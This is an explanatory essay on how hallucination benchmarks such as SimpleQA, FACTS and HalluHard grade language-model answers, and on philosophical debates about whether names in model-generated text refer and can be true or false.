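# When a language model's statement is true or false, and what hallucination tests assume

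## What a factual claim is and what a hallucination test does

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that fails some stated standard, most often truth. A model may give the wrong date for an album, credit a theorem to the wrong mathematician or cite a court case that does not exist. Users have trouble spotting such errors because they tend to read as smoothly as correct statements, so developers and outside researchers have built tests that ask a model questions, check its answers and report a score. That score rests on hundreds or thousands of judgments about whether individual sentences are true. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) observes that the field has no settled operational definition of hallucination. The paper's own definition includes incoherent and unverified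 statements as well as incorrect ones.

### A sentence, its names and the world

A factual claim is a sentence that presents something as true. "Peano taught in Bologna" is a factual claim, while the question "Who was Peano?" is not. The claim is false, because Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician best known for the standard axioms of arithmetic, taught at the University of Turin from the 1880s until the day before he died in 1932. The example comes from Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models*, a paper about whether the words a model produces can stand for anything.

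To judge the claim, a reader first has to know its truth condition, which is what the world must be like for the sentence to be true. Carston, in *Truth-conditional semantics*, describes a theory on which understanding a sentence consists in knowing its truth condition. Here the condition is that Peano, at some time, did some teaching in the city of Bologna. A reader can understand that without knowing where Peano worked, and can then work out what to look up. The sentence doesn't specify whether one guest lecture would count as teaching, so whoever checks the claim has to decide.

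A sentence's truth condition depends partly on what its names stand for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* gives the example of "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States", which is true but becomes false if John McCain's name replaces Obama's. Only the name has changed, so the difference must come from the two names standing for different men. The person, place or thing that a name stands for is its bearer, and the relation between the name and its bearer is reference.

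The same entry treats a phrase such as "is a Democrat" as a function, in the mathematical sense: it takes an object as input and returns "true" or "false". "Taught in" works the same way with two inputs. Write taught-in(*x*, *y*) for the function that returns "true" when *x* taught in *y* and "false" when *x* did not. The truth-value of the example is then

taught-in(bearer of "Peano", bearer of "Bologna").

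If "Peano" stands for nobody, the function has no first input and returns no verdict. If "Peano" stands for someone else, such as a piano teacher in Bologna, the same four words may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives another example. A speaker who knows two people called Boris, a private friend and a former British prime minister, says that Boris likes to party. Whether the remark is true depends on which of them the speaker meant.

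Philosophers disagree about what makes a name refer to its bearer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain this by the history of the name's use. Testing whether a model's statements are true depends on the names in them referring to something. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model that writes a partly accurate biography of Peano. They point out that if "Peano" in that text referred to no one, a reader could not call its claims about Peano true or false.

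### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that computes, given some text, how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. In an example from Baggio and Murphy, GPT-4's tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". To write an answer, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. No separate step in this loop compares a finished sentence with the world. "Peano taught in" may continue with "Turin" or "Bologna", with odds that depend on the model's training and the text so far.

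Developers first train a language model to predict text. They run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust it so that the token that actually came next becomes more likely. Most companies don't publish the details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data and code for every stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *SwaFlow* (2026), a later study that trained other models on the same mix, lists it as 76 percent web pages, 13.6 percent academic documents and 6.9 percent computer code. Wikipedia makes up only 0.04 percent, though many of the web pages presumably repeat what it contains. The training text includes true reports, errors, novels and jokes, and the model learns to continue any of them.

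A model fresh from this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions until it is trained further. Ettinger and colleagues trained the version of Olmo 3 meant for ordinary conversation on sample replies, then on pairs of better and worse replies, and then with rewards for results that a program could verify. They wanted it to give short, helpful answers and to be able to call outside tools, such as a search engine. Search changes the text that the model continues, but not how the model writes. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which the model writes a search request, a program sends it to a search engine and appends the results to the text, and the model goes on predicting from there.

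Since the program usually draws its tokens at random, the same question can get different answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked several models the same questions 100 times each and found that a model's most frequent answer was more likely to be right the more often it came up. Newer models' answers still vary. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4 percent on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, titled the first report from its chatbot benchmark *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

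### From a prompt to a score

A hallucination test has four steps: a prompt, an answer, a comparison with some standard, and a verdict that goes into a score. SimpleQA, the benchmark that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, is a very simple example. Its prompts are 4,326 short questions, each with a stored answer that the makers recorded as correct. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The model can reply in any wording. A grader, which is another language model with written instructions, compares the reply with the stored answer, "Michio Sugeno", and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

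The grading instructions are strict about hedging. One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the stored answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, and so is one that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, and researchers call such a reply an abstention.

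The score comes from counting right, wrong and unattempted answers. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, got 38.2 percent of the questions right and 60.8 percent wrong, and left 1 percent unattempted. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, got only 5.1 percent right, but it also got only 19.6 percent wrong, because it abstained on three questions in four. Which model hallucinates more depends on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those attempted.

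This grader needs no information about Sugeno or the award, since it only compares two pieces of text. Human annotators checked the facts earlier. One wrote the question and an answer, with a web page to support it, and a second independently arrived at the same answer.

Tests differ most in the standard they compare a reply against, and three designs are common. One uses a stored answer, which suits questions with one short reply. For example, a test might ask in which city Peano spent most of his teaching career and store the answer "Turin", so the reply "Bologna" would fail. The quality of a stored answer depends on the people who recorded it. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3 percent of SimpleQA's items are faulty, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents 1,000 questions filtered and revised from the original set, partly because some stored answers were wrong. Cheng and colleagues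 have a similar test, FACTS Parametric, with 2,104 questions whose answers must all be supported by Wikipedia. In another of their tests, FACTS Search, the model may search the web but the grader still relies on a stored answer, so a model's access to search does not show which design a test uses.

In the second design, the test supplies a document and the grader checks the answer against it. FACTS Grounding, from the same suite, gives the model a text of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only that text. One of its documents covers American courts' readings of a budget provision on medical marijuana, and the user asks what the First Circuit concluded. The grader measures faithfulness, which is a statement's agreement with a given text, rather than factuality, which is its agreement with the world. If the document wrongly places Peano in Bologna, a model that repeats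 the mistake passes.

Neither design copes well with long, free answers on any subject, because nobody can store a reply to every claim a model might make or supply a document that covers them all. Short questions have also become too easy for models with search: GPT-5 reached 95.1 percent on SimpleQA that way, according to Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*. Their own test has the grader search for evidence. It opens conversations with 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, has another model ask follow-up questions, and requires the model under test to cite its sources. Outside programming, the grader goes through each reply and extracts atomic claims, short sentences with one piece of information apiece. For each claim it searches the web in up to five rounds, reads the pages and PDFs it selects, and decides whether the cited source is correct and whether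 the source supports the content. A failure on either count makes the claim a hallucination. The rate is then

*H* = hallucinated claims ÷ extracted and verifiable claims,

written as a percentage. It came to about 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the best result in the study.

A grader of this kind would check "Peano taught in Bologna" by looking up Peano's teaching posts. It would find Turin, but probably no page that rules out Bologna. The test therefore needs a rule for whether a claim can be marked false without an explicit denial. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every test contains such rules, whether or not its makers state them. On their account, each test assumes a "reference world" that determines what is true and a policy for handling conflicting sources, and a claim can be true, false or unknown.

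### What a verdict of "false" assumes

Suppose the grader does mark "Peano taught in Bologna" as false, and the mark goes into the model's score. Five assumptions stand behind it.

1. The sentence says something. Mandelkern and Linzen describe ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like an English sentence about Peano. The trail makes no claim, so it cannot be a false one. A verdict of "false" treats the model's output as more than a lookalike of this sort.

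2. The name has exactly one bearer. "Peano" stands for somebody, and in this sentence it stands for one person only, the same person whose career the grader checks.

3. A standard settles the matter. The stored answer, the document or the search results must be enough to decide between true and false. Wei and colleagues write this assumption into their rules for annotators, who had to produce questions with a "single, indisputable answer".

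4. The claim can be judged apart from its text. A grader may see one extracted sentence without the paragraph that held it, where the model might have introduced the story about Bologna as a rumour or as part of a novel. Liu and colleagues ask that extraction keep "X is likely true" distinct from "X is true", and they leave it to the makers of each test to decide which claims to judge.

5. One sampled answer represents the model. On another draw the sentence might have ended in "Turin". A test that asks each question once takes the answer it happened to get as the model's answer.

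## How a name in generated text can refer to someone

"Peano taught in Bologna" can be a false claim about the mathematician from Turin only if the name refers to him. Nobody doubts that it does when a historian writes the sentence. But a language model produces the name by computing which token is likely to come next, and since about 2020 philosophers and linguists have argued about whether a name produced this way refers to anyone. Most of the philosophers in this section think the name does, or may, refer to Peano, which would make the sentence false, but they disagree about what connects the name to him.

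### Names and descriptions

An old answer is that a name stands for whoever fits the information that its users have. Somebody who has never met Barack Obama may have seen him on television and read about his presidency, and all of that fits Obama and nobody else. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, attributes versions of this view to the philosophers Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. He states it roughly as follows. For every name *N* there is a bearer *e* and a description *D* such that

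- *D* applies only to *e*, or at least fits *e* best, and
- competent users of *N* associate *N* with *D*.

On the descriptivist view, the meaning of a name is a description, and the name refers to whatever satisfies it. The American philosopher John Searle later allowed the meaning to be a bundle of descriptions instead of just one. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, illustrates this with Aristotle. One speaker knows that Aristotle taught Alexander, another only that he was the most famous philosopher from Stagira, and a third that he wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*. On Searle's version, all three refer to the same man because each description is part of the name's shared meaning.

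This theory fits language models badly. Koch assumes that current models have no mental states, and therefore no knowledge. Even if a model knew things about Obama, Koch sees no way for it to tell which facts are part of the name's meaning and which only happen to be true of him, such as his share of the vote in an election. If the theory were right, "Peano" in a model's output would probably refer to nobody, and "Peano taught in Bologna" would be neither true nor false.

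But the theory has trouble with human speakers too. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke pointed out that people often refer to someone they know little about or are wrong about. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein. Many people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which doesn't distinguish him from other famous Roman orators, yet they still refer to him. Koch adapts the argument to Martha, who has lived cut off from the news and first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Martha can now repeat this, ask whether it is true, or ask who Obama is. Each time she is talking about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

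Cases of error matter a good deal for hallucination tests. If a name referred to whoever best fits the speaker's information, a speaker who credited Peano with another man's achievements would be referring to the other man, and the mistaken statements would be true. Koch concedes that defenders of descriptions have replies to Kripke, for instance changing the kind of description that links a name to its bearer. Many philosophers nevertheless adopted externalism, the view that a word's reference depends partly on its history and its community of users, not only on what the speaker knows.

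### The chain from a naming to later uses

In Kripke's picture, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him, and the name spreads. Kripke's example is the physicist Richard Feynman. A speaker may have heard Feynman's name in a market place and forgotten who mentioned it. He may be unable to explain a Feynman diagram, or to tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. He still refers to Feynman, because the name reached him through a chain of uses that goes back to Feynman.

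Koch divides the picture into two parts. First, somebody fixes the reference, either by naming a bearer who is present or by stipulating that the name belongs to whatever meets a description. Speakers then pass the name on. A new speaker joins the chain by hearing the name from someone already in it and intending to use it as that person did. Kripke includes this intention because people reuse names. A man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark starts a new chain, even though he got the name from people who used it for the emperor. Kripke thought that words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "water", work in much the same way. Their first users apply the word to some samples, and it then covers whatever is of the same kind.

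On Kripke's account, a person who writes "Peano taught in Bologna" has written something false, because the chain of uses behind the name leads back to a man who taught in Turin. The writer need not know anything else about him. This is why the account appeals to people who want to say that a model, which has no acquaintance with Peano either, can also write something false about him.

### Ants, Luke and a model

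Mandelkern and Linzen make the case with three producers of nearly the same sentence. Some ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, sends the same words as a text message. The sentence is false, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a very short article, which consisted of the single sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The third producer is a language model that developers trained on that same sentence. The argument goes like this:

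1. Luke's message says something false about Peano, while the ants say nothing. So Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. Luke's information does not explain this. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, and he could not tell the two men apart.
3. The history of the word does explain it. Luke's "Peano" comes from an article whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The ants' trail has no such history.
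4. The model's "Peano" comes from the same article. The model received only a string of symbols, but the string had a history of people using it to refer.
5. So if the model's use of the name goes back to Peano in the right way, its word refers to Peano. The model's lack of experiences and beliefs is then no obstacle, since Luke's experiences and beliefs did not secure his reference either.

Luke does have some trivial beliefs, for example that "Peano" is the name of Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that these beliefs don't explain how he refers to Peano, even if he also infers that people called the man Peano in his lifetime. In their example, contemporaries called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and the two men got their present names only later. Luke could still use "Peano" to refer to Peano.

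The third step draws on two thought experiments by Hilary Putnam, the other main founder of externalism. On Twin Earth, a planet that looks exactly like ours, the liquid in the rivers has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H2O here and to XYZ there, apparently because people on each planet have used it for a different liquid. Putnam's other case is about elms and beeches, which many people cannot tell apart. Someone who points at an elm and says "This is a beech" has still said something false. Part of Putnam's explanation is that ordinary speakers defer to experts about which tree "beech" refers to.

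All this is an argument against the view that text alone cannot give a word its reference. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared the language model to a very intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It never sees a coconut, so they argue that it never learns what "coconut" means. An externalist can grant that the octopus knows nothing about coconuts, much as Luke knows hardly anything about Peano, and still ask whether its word refers to them.

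Mandelkern and Linzen leave open the condition in the fifth step. In an earlier version of their paper, they ask whether the model is part of a linguistic community whose uses of "Peano" trace back to Peano. They have no decisive answer, but they take the apparently ordinary way chatbots converse as prima facie evidence that it is. They also consider whether members of a community must draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They don't expect this to be a problem for a language model, because connections between words are what it learns from text.

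Their last thought experiment is about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to use it and one day writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Most people would presumably say that he has joined the speech community and referred to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world does not rule out reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because a sceptic may admit Izzy to the community on the grounds that he is a human being with a mind.

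So "Peano taught in Bologna" is false on this account if the model's use of the name has the right kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen lean towards thinking it does. They also mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's proposal that a model's words can refer even though the model does not belong to the community.

### Whether the chain needs an intention

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that Kripke required more than a causal history of this sort. Kripke occasionally wrote of a causal connection between a name and its bearer, but when he explained how a name passes from one speaker to the next, he required the receiver to intend to use it with the same reference. A speaker's "Nixon" refers to Nixon because the person who taught him the name used it for Nixon and because he intends his own use to match. If someone instead takes the emperor's name, "Napoleon", and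 gives it to a pet aardvark, the aardvark's name has a causal history that leads back to the emperor but does not refer to him, because the owner does not intend to keep the earlier reference. If models have no intentions, a model that picks up "Peano" from its training text meets only half of Kripke's condition.

Mandelkern and Linzen consider this worry and reject a demanding version of it, on which a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because Luke would then have referred to Gödel. They find a modest version more plausible, on which a speaker needs only an implicit intention to use the name as her community does. A small child has this kind of intention without being able to talk about reference or communities. Luke has it and ants do not, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have it. They warn against setting a higher standard for models than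 for children.

Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents a model's words from referring if models can have intentions to refer, or if reference does not depend on deferring to other users. He doubts that either condition holds, so he does not judge "Peano taught in Bologna" true or false when a model writes it. The sentence would be false if "Peano" referred to Peano, but he thinks the history of the name does not establish that it does.

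Koch tries to satisfy Kripke without crediting models with intentions. He argues that when a speaker first learns a name, something must ensure that her use will continue the use of others. In people this is an intention. In a model, Koch argues, the design does the same job, because pre-training adjusts the model to use words as people use them in the training text. Later uses need no particular intention, since people use familiar names more or less automatically, and a name keeps its reference unless the speaker decides to use it for something else. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like the aardvark, and a model cannot decide to name an aardvark. Koch admits that this depends on how developers happen to build models, and that someone could train a system to deviate. On his account the sentence about Bologna is false, because "Peano" has inherited its reference from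 the training text.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes the claim that models are built to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. A model uses statistics to represent words as positions in a mathematical space, and nobody has shown that people learn words like this. People can also use words to do things a model cannot, such as draw attention to a red beach ball in front of them. Green also objects to Koch's condition for later uses of a name. Suppose a speaker mentions Barack Obama several times and then says she had no intention of referring to anyone. She meets the condition, because she never intended to use the name differently, but her remark would make listeners doubt that she was referring to the former president. Green would require an intention to refer, though it could be implicit.

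Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was describing what developers build models to do, whatever the mechanism inside. He adds that a person who could not apologise or give warnings would still be able to use names. This seems right, since none of the differences Green lists is about whom a name stands for. A model that writes "Peano taught in Bologna" departs from its better sources, but its statement is still about Peano. Koch's account seems weaker where many people share a name, because pre-training rewards the model for predicting the word, whichever person it stands for.

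Green has a separate argument that a model's names refer, based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act. In a phatic act, a speaker utters words as parts of a language with a grammar, but does not have to understand them. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" while knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. Someone else could then report that Green said "Mbwa anabweka", but not that he said that the dog barks, since that would imply that he understood the words. The words would still have their usual meaning, so he could have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of those letters would contain no words, because grammar had no part in producing the pattern. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meaning. On this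 view, when a model writes "Peano taught in Bologna", the sentence is false because its words have their usual English meanings.

Koch answers that a phatic act also needs an intention. Austin wrote that the speaker utters the words "as belonging to" a vocabulary, and a cough that sounds like "go" is not the word "go". Koch also doubts that a command of grammar can link a name to one particular bearer. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, somebody has that name, he has not referred to that person, although his grammar is faultless. Green's account needs an answer to this example, because models sometimes make up names. If a model invents an author for a paper that doesn't exist, and a real person has the same name, it would be odd to conclude that the model said something false about that person.

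### Why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen

Ostertag argues that the history of a word is not enough to explain its reference, even for human speakers. He calls the view that a word's history is enough "naive externalism", and notes that Mandelkern and Linzen explore it without explicitly endorsing it. His argument relies on a theory of explanation in which every question of the form "Why did this happen?" is short for "Why did this happen rather than that?", and a good answer has to name something that makes the difference.

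His example is paresis, a disease that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one in ten of them. John has paresis, and José and Maryan do not. If someone asks why John has paresis and the other two do not, a good answer is that he had untreated syphilis and they did not, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis.

The naive externalist can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H2O rather than to XYZ, because H2O played a part in the history of the word and XYZ did not. But that history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than to oxygen. Every sample of H2O contains oxygen, so oxygen has been present throughout the word's history too.

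Ostertag tries four repairs:

- *Tracing back.* Our use of "water" traces back to H2O through a series of causes. It traces back to oxygen through the same series.
- *Deferring to experts.* Ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" in the presence of H2O. Whenever they do so, they are also in the presence of oxygen.
- *Pure samples.* Perhaps chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure H2O, which is not true of pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, and drinking water is not pure.
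- *Scientific talk only.* Perhaps ordinary speakers defer to what chemists say in scientific exchanges. Then something has to explain how they defer to exactly those uses, and the naive externalist has ruled out an appeal to beliefs and abilities. Besides, chemists' usage varies even at work. A chemist who wants more warm water for a bath accepts a normal mixture of isotopes, while one who runs a sensitive experiment on isotopes may not.

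One could reject the theory of explanation and simply answer that "water" refers to H2O because its use goes back to H2O. Ostertag responds that this explains very little to anyone who knows that the use of "water" also goes back to oxygen.

He makes this argument about "water", but something similar seems to hold for people's names. Whenever someone used "Peano" in Peano's presence, his left hand was there too, yet the name does not refer to the hand. Presumably the people who named him and talked about him had a person in mind. So a name's history alone does not fully explain what it refers to, whether people or machines use it. It is less clear that the argument counts against models in particular. If human speakers have already settled that "Peano" names a man and not a hand, a model that can borrow the name from them does not need to settle it again. Whether it can borrow the name depends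 on the dispute about intentions.

### Naming practices and the lineage of words

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks much of the debate has started from the wrong kind of theory. Many philosophers have asked whether a model's internal states are about the world, as a person's thoughts are. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, for example, suggest that a model may gain a connection to the world when developers train it further on people's judgments of which answers are true. Grindrod finds it strange that this relatively small step should give a model's words meaning, when models owe most of their ability to pre-training. Pre-training alone does not aim to connect words to the world, since a model would presumably learn to predict text just as well in an invented language whose words referred to nothing. Grindrod therefore turns to theories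 of public language, on which a speaker uses a system that other people already maintain.

One of these comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that every name has a naming practice, a body of information, some of it possibly false, that the public associates with the bearer. Producers deal with the bearer directly, can recognise him and can add to the information. Consumers only take the information up, as everybody alive today does with "Aristotle". They use the name in the full sense, but they depend on producers. Grindrod holds that a language model is a consumer and can never be a producer. As evidence that models have taken up the information, he notes that they answer questions about bearers and can rephrase or expand their answers. Even without special training, some earlier models did well at recognising what kind of thing a name stands for, such as a person for "Barbara"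 and an organisation for "NHS".

On this version of Evans, "Peano taught in Bologna" is false because the naming practice behind "Peano" is about the man whom colleagues and students knew in Turin. The model has added misinformation about him, as a careless historian might. Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in a particular naming practice, but Grindrod leaves this condition out. He thinks its main purpose is to settle which of several meanings a word has on a given occasion, and suggests that other things, such as the text that follows, might settle that instead. Someone who shares Ostertag's view of intentions will probably think this gives up the part of Evans's account that mattered.

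Grindrod's other theory, from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, relies less on the speaker's state of mind. On her account, speakers and hearers keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because it is useful to both. Statements survive because they tend to give hearers true beliefs, and they do this by corresponding to possible states of affairs. A bee's dance works similarly, since its features correspond to the presence of nectar. A particular word gets its meaning from its lineage, the series of earlier uses that explains why it has appeared again, and the speaker's state of mind on the occasion is not essential.

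An ant trail has no such lineage, because only coincidence gives it the shape of a word. A model produces "Peano", by contrast, because people have used the name for certain purposes and training has made the model sensitive to how they did so. The sentence about Bologna belongs to the lineage of English statements. It corresponds to a state of affairs in which Peano taught in Bologna, and since he did not, it is false. Grindrod denies the same status to a very simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the word before it, because he thinks that its analysis is too shallow to capture why people use words. It's hard to see where the line would fall. Both programs learn from patterns in human text, and the difference between them looks like one of degree. (Whether a whole sentence can say something when no speaker stands behind it is a separate question.)

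### What the designers intended

Wheeler agrees with Koch that a model's sentences have truth-values, but denies that the model is part of any chain. He says training uses internet posts purely as data about word sequences. He compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it makes no difference that Kant meant something by his sentences. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's answer to him that it doesn't pick up names in the way Koch describes. This adds little, because its answers also included the statement that it has no view of its own workings and was repeating published accounts.

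Wheeler argues that a language model's output can be true or false because of what its designers built it to do. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be true because its designers built it to display the true temperature. Wheeler holds that the designers of language models likewise set out to build something that gives true and relevant answers. On this view, "Peano taught in Bologna" is false in the same way that a broken thermostat's display is false.

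Wheeler's example with a name is an automatic e-mail. He and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account. When their bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", nobody at the bank has either of them in mind, but the name still refers to one of them. This works because the bank and its customers share an understanding of what the names in such messages are for, and because one of the two Samuels once filled in a form. Wheeler thinks that a language model lacks even this remote connection to a speaker who meant someone. He imagines an exact copy of a language model that arose by accident. It would produce the same sentences, but they would not be true or false, because nobody designed it and no human writing had shaped it.

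The account is less clear about whom a name refers to. Wheeler suggests that a model treats a name rather like a description, as if Searle's theory were true of the model. This causes no problem with Peano, because many texts discuss him and most of what they say fits him. But if the training text mentions a person only once, and wrongly, that person is in the same position as Peano was for Luke. The description might fit someone else, and then Kripke's objection applies again. The appeal to design also depends on what the designers wanted, so it suits a question-answering chatbot better than a model built to write novels.

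### Theories without human-centred conditions

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), are externalists who think that the outputs of AI systems can refer. But they argue that the standard externalist theories don't apply to AI systems without changes, because the theories have what they call "crippling anthropocentric biases" (quoted in Mandelkern and Linzen). Kripke and Evans were writing about people, so they described reference in terms of what people do and think. Cappelen and Dever propose to remove from such a theory the features that happen to belong to human communication, which should leave a more abstract pattern that many kinds of creature could fit.

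Their book does not deal specifically with large language models, but Koch tries the method on them. He starts from an early theory by Evans, who wanted to explain how a name can change its bearer. Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it, meaning the source of most of that information, whether or not it is true. By information Evans meant beliefs and similar mental states. Koch replaces these with a model's stored statistics about the words that surround a name. Those statistics come from texts written by people who got most of their information about Peano, directly or through others, from Peano himself. So the model's "Peano" refers to him. The sentence about Bologna is false, and it would still be false if most of what the model had learned about Peano were wrong.

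It is hard to say which features of human communication one may remove, and the method alone doesn't settle it. Koch's replacement works if having beliefs is just the human way of storing information. But someone who thinks reference requires an intention can reply that a pattern without one is no longer reference. Cappelen and Max Deutsch defend part of the answer elsewhere, arguing that people can refer without deferring to their community. Ostertag cites their work as a possible way out.

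### People refer and words do not

Baggio and Murphy reject an assumption that all the accounts above share, that words refer to things. They follow the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1950 that referring is something people do with words. On their internalist view, a word is a kind of instruction to the mind of a hearer or reader, and it gets its meaning from concepts there. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same marks, but she treats them differently because she suspects that Luke meant something. On this view, the difference is in the reader, and neither the marks on the screen nor the marks in the sand refer to anything.

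Some of Baggio and Murphy's arguments concern words other than names. It is hard to say what object stands at the beginning of a chain for "democracy" or "love". "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a model is not anywhere in the relevant sense. They also imagine two men, John and James, hunting each other. One can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John unathletically but skilfully. Both statements can describe what happened, yet no single event could be both skilful and unskilful. Baggio and Murphy conclude that such sentences describe how people represent the world rather than the world directly. These examples may limit externalism, but they do not apply to "Peano". Early in their paper, Baggio and Murphy even accept that Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is valid for proper names and words like "water", though they later deny that a model's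 words can refer at all.

They also imagine a model whose entire training data consists of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They think this model would obviously tell us nothing about reference, even if it became as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree, because the ants' sentences have no history of anyone referring to anything. The two models write the same sentences and differ only in the history of their data, which is the difference that externalists think matters.

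If Baggio and Murphy are right, "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only on a human reader's interpretation of it. They are uncomfortable with this result because it would leave readers with much of the responsibility for deciding what is true, and different readers could defend different interpretations. They consider treating the character that a chatbot plays as a member of the linguistic community, since users talk to that character. But the character, like the model, lacks the mental structures that people need to refer.

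Their preferred solution is that a text can be about something even though neither its words nor the model refers to it. A model's summary of research on electrons is about electrons because the same claims would be about electrons if a person had made them. Likewise, "Peano taught in Bologna" is about Peano and Bologna, and a grader can mark it false because it would be false if a person had written it. To apply this test, the grader has to know what a person would have meant by the sentence, including which Peano they would have meant.

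## Whether recombined text says anything true or false

Even if "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano and "Bologna" to the city, that isn't enough to make "Peano taught in Bologna" a claim. A historian who writes that sentence is making a claim, and a photocopy of the page repeats it. But a model mostly writes sentences that nobody has written before. If no author ever claimed that Peano taught in Bologna, it is not obvious what a grader is marking as false. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) makes the related point that a chain of uses may explain whom a name stands for, but not how a model selects and combines what it has learned about the name in a given context.

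### Old words in new sentences

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a view they call bibliotechnism, that language models, like printing presses and photocopiers, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's text can have only derivative meaning, which it gets from earlier text by someone who meant it. Text can get its meaning this way even when it is copied by accident. If a page from a biography blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the copies still refers to the poet.

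A sentence recombined from training text has no single original. Lederman and Mahowald examine such sentences using *n*-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based only on the *n* − 1 words before it. A unigram model uses no previous words, so in effect it draws words at random from its training text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the model happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order only by chance.

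A bigram model looks one word back. Suppose its entire training text is two true sentences, the second about the poet Giosuè Carducci:

- Peano taught in Turin.
- Carducci taught in Bologna.

After "Peano" the model always writes "taught", and after "taught" it always writes "in". In the training text "Turin" follows "in" once and "Bologna" follows it once, so the model picks each city half the time. Once it has started with "Peano", the probability of the false sentence is

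P(taught | Peano) × P(in | taught) × P(Bologna | in) = 1 × 1 × ½ = ½.

Every pair of neighbouring words comes from a true sentence. If the model starts with each name half the time, it produces four sentences equally often, two apparently true and two apparently false. A hallucination test would give a hallucination rate of 50 percent.

Lederman and Mahowald would probably deny that any of the four is true or false. In their example, a bigram model writes "Shakespeare wrote plays", and "Shakespeare" influences "plays" only through "wrote". Here "Peano" has no influence at all on the choice of city. A model that conditioned on the previous three words could only continue "Peano taught in" with "Turin", but then it would just be copying.

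A different program could produce the same false sentence, and on Lederman and Mahowald's account that sentence would be meaningful. The program takes a sentence, finds the names and replaces each with a name drawn at random from its training text. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might return "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if no person has ever considered it. Given the sentence about Carducci, it might return "Peano taught in Bologna". Because the program reliably keeps the grammatical structure of the original sentence, its output inherits what they call the "glue" that holds a sentence together, as well as the meanings of the words.

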